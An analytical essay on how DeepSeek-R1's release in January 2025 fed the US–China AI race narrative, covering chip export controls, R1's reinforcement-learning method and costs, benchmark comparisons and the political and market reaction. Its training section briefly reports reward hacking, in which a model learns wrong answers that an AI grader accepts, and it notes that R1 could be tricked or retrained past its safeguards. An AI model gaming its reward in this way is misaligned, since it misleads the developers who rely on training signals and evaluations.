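# DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning models of early 2025: why they strengthened the idea of an AI race

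## The AI race, chip controls and safety work before January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. It performed nearly as well as the best reasoning models American companies were then selling, and it cost far less to use. DeepSeek also published it with open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify the model's trained parameters. The release became world news within a week. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to a Washington think-tank analyst's testimony to the US Congress (Allen, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of its market value in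 a single day.

Much of the turn towards competition came before most people had heard of DeepSeek. This makes it harder to test the common view that R1 made governments and companies worry more about competition and did nothing for safety.

The claim is that R1 was a capability shock that strengthened race framing without adding safety resources. A capability shock is a model release or result that abruptly changes what many people believe about AI's abilities or about who leads. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries or companies in which coming second is the main danger. Safety resources are the money, staff, institutions, research and binding rules devoted to preventing harm from AI. A budget or a legal duty to test models adds to these resources, but a minister's speech about AI risk does not. Judging either part of the claim requires knowing how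 strong race framing was, and how large safety resources were, on the day before R1's release.

### The race story from 2017 to 2024

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the things China lacked. It also called for early work on safety risks, and for China to be able to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025.

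Americans took notice of China's 2030 goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is sharply critical of the race story, dates the fear of losing to China from that summer. By 2018, technology companies were using that fear to argue against regulation. Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They judged China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions.

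Schmidt and Work described an open-ended competition over talent, factories, military adoption and democratic values, in which a country could be somewhat behind and still do well. That view changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, officials around President Biden came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a decisive advantage. If that is right, second place is worth very little, and policy becomes highly sensitive to the perceived lead, meaning how far ahead of its nearest rival a country or company believes itself to be. A cheap Chinese model close to the American frontier was therefore more alarming in a race to AGI than it would have been in the competition of 2021.

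By late 2024 the idea of an AI race had reached official recommendations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, submitted its annual report on 19 November. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the defence department's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before others. They offered almost no evidence that China had an AGI programme of its own. The recommendation was not binding, but it shows how far race framing had gone two months before R1. In December a bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report on AI policy, which Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in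 *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, present as guidance for a global race for leadership. In January 2025, according to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China.

### How the chip controls work

Export controls are government rules that require a licence for selling certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled goods and an Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to buy. For some goods it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally rejects licence applications. The rules also cover certain foreign products that depend on American technology, software or equipment. Without that provision the controls would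 be much less effective, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's best chips.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. The main chip export rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes licence requirements for advanced AI chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. It also describes limits on Americans who help Chinese factories make such chips. Officials gave military reasons, including weapons development and faster battlefield decisions, and also cited human rights abuses. One official pointed to China's aim of leading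 the world in AI by 2030.

The chip rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. Interconnect speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia got a chip under one threshold far sooner than officials expected. Allen reports that they had assumed designing such a chip would take years. Nvidia builds spare circuits and fuses into its chips to cope with manufacturing defects, and by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips, it slowed their connections without reducing their processing power. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell in China. The H800 was the equivalent version of the newer H100, and DeepSeek says it trained its models on H800s.

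Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap in the controls until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, but that figure includes other products, and nobody has published a count of the H800s. Allen concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects this failure in the early controls, which does not show that chip controls cannot work.

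The new rules of 17 October 2023 dropped the interconnect test. In its place, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains, the bureau restricted any chip that exceeded either a performance threshold or a new threshold for "performance density". The arithmetic is simple:

- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992.
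- Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) gives the main cut-offs as a score of 4,800 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more combined with high density. The density test stops a designer from splitting one large chip into several small ones that each pass. The new rule restricted both the A800 and the H800. The bureau also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country.

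Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed legal because it scores 2,368 (148 × 16) on a large piece of silicon. The H20 is weak at training models, but its fast memory lets it run finished models well. In December 2024 the bureau restricted this type of memory, called high-bandwidth memory, along with more manufacturing tools. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List but still allowed sales of the H20.

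The last large step was the "diffusion" rule, announced on 13 January 2025 and meant to stop China from getting at American computing power through third countries. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) Biden's staff explained that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) sets out three tiers:

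| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 partners | No licence needed |
| II | Most of the world | Licences through approved data centres, with ceilings on total computing power |
| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

The bureau also controlled model weights for the first time, but only the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

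Some of the thinking behind the chip controls came from people worried about AI in general. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by an opponent of the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that a government can manage dangerous AI by managing the hardware. The essay argues that between 2021 and 2022 a concern about misuse by anyone narrowed into a concern about China. The rules fit this account fairly well, since they limited who could buy chips and did not require American developers to test their models. On the definition above, the controls count mostly as competition rather than safety work, although their defenders would reply that a longer American lead leaves more time for caution.

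### Safety work at the end of 2024

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023, around its summit at Bletchley Park, building on a task force with £100 million in initial funding. The American institute, announced the same week, was part of the standards agency NIST and had about $10 million for 2024. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 would soon rival, and a new Claude model from Anthropic before their release. The companies gave them access voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release. The Cairo Review essay credits the process that began at Bletchley with producing, within about 18 months, a network of such institutes and working links to the leading companies.

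The companies also had their own safety rules, which they could rewrite at any time. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In each, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches the threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write or keep such frameworks. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese; DeepSeek did not sign.

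There were few binding rules on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act was in force, but its requirements for makers of general-purpose models would not apply until August 2025. California's legislature passed a frontier model safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024 after a campaign in which opponents warned, among other things, that it would let China take the lead. The main federal requirement for American frontier developers came from Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government no power to intervene, and the next president could revoke it with another order.

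### From 13 to 23 January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The Commerce Department announces the diffusion rule. |
| 14 January | Biden orders agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. |
| 15 January | The Commerce Department announces the "foundry rule", which tightens checks on who may have advanced chips made at factories such as TSMC's. |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI. |
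| 21 January | Trump presents Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new order on American leadership in AI. |

The Biden administration was still tightening chip controls in its last week. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treats the diffusion rule and the order on data-centre sites as parts of one effort to strengthen American leadership. The new administration shared that aim but disagreed about how to achieve it.

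Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, so the repeal is easily misread as a response to R1. The Republican platform had already promised it in July 2024. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House, confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked the AI order as part of a bulk repeal. Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025) counts 78 Biden actions in that repeal, beginning with racial equity programmes, and in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) Trump opened with complaints about diversity policy, inflation and the border. Transformer quotes David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, as later saying that R1 proved the repeal right. This is good evidence of how the administration used R1 after the decision, but it doesn't suggest that R1 caused it.

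Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, when specialists had been discussing R1 for three days. In it he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", told officials to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. He did not mention China or DeepSeek. R1 probably had little to do with the order, which followed from his repeal of Biden's order three days earlier and came four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

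Several matters were still undecided that evening. Trump had not settled the future of the American safety institute. Companies did not yet have to comply with most of the diffusion rule, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, and nobody had written the action plan. If R1 changed American policy, its effect is most likely to appear in these decisions.

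## What R1 and the other reasoning models showed, and at what cost

R1 could influence those decisions only by changing what people believed about AI or about China. DeepSeek's papers show that a Chinese company had come within months of the best American models and had then published its method. They don't support the claim, circulating that week, that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also disputed that claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

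### o1 and o3

R1's basic technique was already public in outline. A company first pretrains a language model by training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. To make a reasoning model, the company then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to a success more likely. OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, having applied reinforcement learning to its chain of thought, the written steps a reasoning model produces before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop failing approaches.

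On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning. It also rose with the computing power o1 used on each question, so a company could now get better answers from a model after training had ended.

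OpenAI published these scores but not the method behind them. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, showing only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked but had to figure out the method themselves.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented results from a stronger model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its scores on a set of puzzles that people find easy and earlier models could hardly solve. The best score among OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. At later prices that is roughly $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this o3 on some of the public puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so the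 scores are weak evidence of how well the eventual product would perform. They were still a bigger step in ability than anything DeepSeek showed a month later.

ARC Prize could only guess how o3 worked. It suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, used a second model to judge them, and relied on reasoning examples that experts had written and labelled. DeepSeek then reached o1's level with a simpler method.

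### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. Its researchers explained the next stage in a paper that they posted in January 2025 and later expanded, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. Each training step went roughly like this:

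1. The training software picks 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, that a program can mark.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer after.
3. A program rewards each correct answer. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. There is a further reward for keeping to the required format.
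4. The software compares each reward with the other 15 for the same question.
5. Training makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

The researchers call this group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Step 4 gives each answer a number, its "advantage". If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards for the 16 answers, the advantage of answer i is:

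Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and leave the format reward aside:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
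| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training strongly reinforces a right answer when most of the others are wrong, and strongly discourages a wrong answer when most of the others are right. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some hard problems sometimes. This is one reason *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats building V3 as most of the difficulty.

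The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. When the researchers compared the two methods on a smaller model, the older one did nearly as well once they had tuned it carefully. GRPO's main advantage was probably that it needed fewer computing resources and was easier to use.

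The researchers also avoided using an AI model to grade answers to the reasoning problems. Over long training, a model tends to find wrong answers that such a grader accepts, which is known as reward hacking. Without an AI grader, the method works best where a program can check the result. DeepSeek therefore left out mathematical proofs, and the researchers say that writing is hard to reward reliably.

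During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over several attempts. Its answers also grew longer, although the researchers didn't reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. These results are strong evidence that a company can get long, self-correcting reasoning without collecting large numbers of human solutions.

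The result is weaker evidence that the model developed this way of reasoning on its own, because V3 had already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including what the researchers call a significant volume of reasoning traces. They conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for this kind of reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out.

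R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make a usable product, Guo and colleagues went back to the V3 base model and trained it on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning again, with a reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning included scores from AI models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

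The training stages added after R1-Zero raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model handles everyday requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in contest mathematics. The later stages mostly made the model pleasant to use, though they also improved its coding.

### R1 beside o1

The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. They are of historical interest now, but they show what people were reacting to.

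| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
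| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek listed 11 scores for both R1 and o1, and Epoch AI counted six wins for o1. Two of those six are the rating and the percentile from the same programming contests, so on separate tests the result is five each. I would not give much weight to such a small margin, because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and copied its scores from OpenAI's reports.

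Companies also tend to publish the tests that suit their own model, so Epoch AI expected that o1 was still slightly better overall. Blind votes by users agreed with the tests. On 24 January, after an adjustment for style, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers.

### What the training cost

The widely quoted $6 million is the cost of training V3, before the reasoning training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek disclosed the equivalent figures for R1 only in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

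| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

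Together that makes $5.87 million. The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's reported hours, though some people suspected the company of hiding the true number. V3 is a mixture of experts, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million, and concludes that V3 follows the usual relation between size, data and cost.

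DeepSeek's engineers did save money through skill. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while exchanging data. This overlap mattered a great deal because chips running a mixture-of-experts model constantly exchange data, and the H800's connections had been deliberately slowed.

Neither figure is the cost of creating R1 from nothing. They exclude:

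- earlier research and test runs, including trials on a smaller model with A100 chips before the full R1 run
- salaries and other running costs of the company
- the up-front purchase of the chips, which a rental price spreads over many projects
- the earlier DeepSeek models on which its engineers developed much of V3's design.

These items probably cost much more than $6 million. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates of V3's total cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Epoch AI later studied spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of each company's research computing.

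American companies' totals include the same kinds of spending, so a fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper, which is impressive but far from a thousand times.

The prices users paid differed more. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so the prices are poor evidence of what either model cost to build.

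Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Biden's order. A developer could now come close to the best models on sale while staying far below that threshold.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

Amodei judged that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older and that its low cost was roughly what the trend predicted. He reasoned that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a new model as good as the American ones, which were up to a year old, should cost three to four times less. V3 was somewhat worse than they were, which he counted as another factor of two. Using the fourfold figure, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is in line with what he says about Sonnet.

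Amodei's claim that V3 is "on trend" is plausible but hasn't been shown, because it depends on the fourfold figure, which he offers as a guess. His own team's estimate in 2020 was 1.68 times a year, from better algorithms alone. At that rate, the trend would predict a model only about 3.4 times cheaper, and V3 would be well ahead of it. He has reasons for the higher number, since the old one excludes hardware improvements and progress has probably sped up. He also had an interest in the answer, as the head of a competitor and a supporter of tighter chip controls.

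The evidence better supports his estimate of the gap in time. Epoch AI compared V3 with American models in January 2025 and put DeepSeek about six months behind. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it later found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. R1 scored 139.3 on this index, between OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, released four months before R1, and the full o1 at 142.7, released one month before. R1's lag was therefore at the narrow end of the range. American companies still led, and OpenAI was already preparing to release o3.

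Amodei thought the gap in reasoning models was so small because this kind of reinforcement learning was new and companies were spending little on it. Raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million therefore produced huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could join in. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 fits this explanation well. Amodei expected this early period to end quickly as American companies spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on this stage of training.

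That has not clearly happened. Epoch AI estimated that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, from any country, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the top American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart, though a difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months. A delay of a few months also leaves a follower further behind in ability than it used to, because the frontier score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

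### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

In late January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. If the researchers were right, R1 would be weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could do alone, and its low cost would partly reflect work that OpenAI had paid for.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that the web pages collected for V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that the researchers did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, they told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

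Outsiders cannot fully check DeepSeek's denial, because the company has not published its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as could be expected in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, refereed the paper. He could not be completely sure the denial was true, but said that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those results suggest that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI, but they do not rule out that it did. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, so the most useful material would have been hard to get. On the public evidence, deliberate copying is unproven and probably not the main reason for R1's success.

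DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families by training them on its 800,000 examples. It published these models too, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Epoch AI says this helps explain OpenAI's secrecy, since a limited number of reasoning examples can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

### What R1 gave people reason to believe

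The American lead was a matter of months, and in reasoning models it was briefly even shorter, so anyone who thought that chip controls had put American companies years ahead had good reason to change their mind. People who had followed V3 in December had less to learn from R1, and Amodei thought V3 should have drawn the attention instead. He suspected that R1 drew it partly because users could read its chain of thought.

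Catching up also looked cheaper, but only for a company that already had a strong pretrained model, thousands of chips and skilled engineers. Such a company could add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars. R1 did not show that a newcomer could build a reasoning model from scratch for $6 million, or that the leading companies could now spend less. Amodei expected the leading companies to put any savings into larger models, which makes the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares hard to justify on technical grounds.

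The change was perhaps greatest for open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen team had already released a preview of an open reasoning model, but R1 was the first open one to come this close to o1. By September 2025 it had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there. Sun thought that R1 might have influenced almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Governments could still restrict chip sales, but neither they nor DeepSeek could withdraw the weights or the method once they were public.

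None of this involved a new kind of harm. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, but earlier models had the same problems. R1 made a known level of ability available to many more people, and to people in China first. It was new mainly in who had built it and how cheaply, which made it much easier to read as news about a race than as a warning about AI.

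## How a model release became a story about losing to China

On 20 January 2025, R1 was news mainly to people who followed AI for a living. By the evening of 27 January, the president and the leader of the Senate Democrats had both treated it as a warning that the United States could lose its lead. In the intervening week, many people had tried the app and investors had sold Nvidia's shares, but DeepSeek had published nothing that changed what was known about R1's abilities.

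### From 20 to 27 January

DeepSeek's app came out slightly before R1. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a collection of reactions from that week, includes a post by technology investor Olivia Moore, who noted that the app had launched on 11 January, had entered the US top ten and was getting about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide. She wrote that reviewers saw it as a free version of OpenAI's paid models.

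The idea of an AI race with China predated R1. On 21 January Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post*. According to Transformer, he used it to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter about China's surging abilities, with a five-point plan. The ad ran one day after R1's release, so Wang had probably planned it before he knew how R1 would do.

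On Friday 24 January, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, called R1 a "profound gift to the world" in a post quoted in Kowatek's *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store*. On Sunday he called it "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase that 404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core* and many others repeated. Free technology benefits anyone who funds start-ups, but the comparison to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, implied that a rival was getting ahead. That weekend DeepSeek's app became the top free app in several countries, including the United States, according to MacRumors' *Budget AI Model DeepSeek Overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* (2025).

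Nvidia's shares were down 15% on Monday morning, after the company's value had risen by nearly $3 trillion over three years, McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. By the close, Nvidia had lost just under $600 billion, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, put the loss across all American shares at more than $1 trillion.

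Politicians responded within hours. Trump, speaking to House Republicans near Miami, called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" and told them to be "laser-focused on competing to win". The Hill's *Trump* also quotes him as saying that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development" because companies would spend less, a remark that later retellings usually omit.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short speech to the Senate that Monday, Schumer referred to "today's announcement from China", although DeepSeek had announced R1 seven days earlier. In a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, apparently given the next day, he dated the event to "yesterday" and said that the app had become the most downloaded within hours of the announcement. He seems to have been dating the event from the Monday of the market fall rather than from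 the model's release. He went on to warn that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", and that R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first.

### What investors were afraid of

The most quoted number in the race story came from the market fall, but investors were mainly worried about demand for chips, not a Chinese victory. Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips companies are expected to buy in future years. If a company can train a good model with far less computing power, its rivals might cut their orders. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, gave Meyer a slightly different explanation. He thought investors had decided that a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain, in which case spending many times more to be first would not be worthwhile.

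Both explanations imply less spending on AI, whereas a race implies more. A government that truly meant to outbuild China would have been good news for Nvidia. Schumer and others turned a worry about American companies' profits into a worry about American power, and called for more investment in response to a day when investors feared there had been too much. Ben Ansell, a political scientist whom Meyer quotes, predicted that Trump would not want to look like the president who lost the AI lead, and that the scale of investment would "get ever and ever bigger".

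Ansell's forecast has held up better than the judgment of the investors who sold. A year later, the technology writer M.G. Siegler still thought R1 had mattered, but he described the episode as a "Sputnik Moment" that sputtered, because cheap open models had neither ended the AI boom nor replaced the expensive closed ones.

### Why the alarm came when it did

DeepSeek released V3, arguably a bigger technical surprise than R1, in December. GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025) says the company began attracting more attention in the AI industry then, with a model that DeepSeek described as equal to American ones and cheaper to train. Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek* says DeepSeek had been a big story in technology "since the holidays" but that Wall Street took it up only in the last week of January. Stanford HAI also says that close analysts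 had watched the company for some time, while its success came as a surprise in the wider American discussion.

Several things probably explain the delay. Coverage of V3 focused on training costs, which few people outside the industry can judge. R1 came inside a free app, so a senator's staff or a fund manager could ask it a question and watch it reason. Its release also drew little attention at first because it came on 20 January, when American markets were closed for a public holiday and the inauguration dominated the news. The next day Trump presented Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion. That may have made the later shock worse, because readers could compare this sum with DeepSeek's training bill of about $6 million, and few knew how little the smaller figure covered.

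The news that a Chinese app was number one in America also spread easily because people needed no technical knowledge to understand it. Americans had spent recent weeks arguing about TikTok, another popular Chinese app, and trying Chinese alternatives as a ban on it drew near. By the time the story reached the general press, some details were mixed up. Meyer's article gives December as R1's release date and under $6 million as its cost, but both are V3's.

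Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found that Chinese state-linked and pro-China accounts celebrated the release and presented it as a threat to American dominance. These accounts probably didn't make much difference in Washington, where plenty of Americans were posting the same thing to far larger audiences.

R1's abilities were part of the reason for the alarm. If it had been a poor model, people would have deleted the app, and specialists would not have been impressed on 20 January or confirmed the story on 27 January. But the alarm's timing depended on an app chart and a stock price, and the week shows that a new capability can cause a shock well after it appears.

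### How good is the Sputnik comparison?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. The satellite did little except send a radio signal, which amateurs across America could pick up. The rocket mattered more, because a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. President Eisenhower played down the launch, unlike his opponents in Congress.

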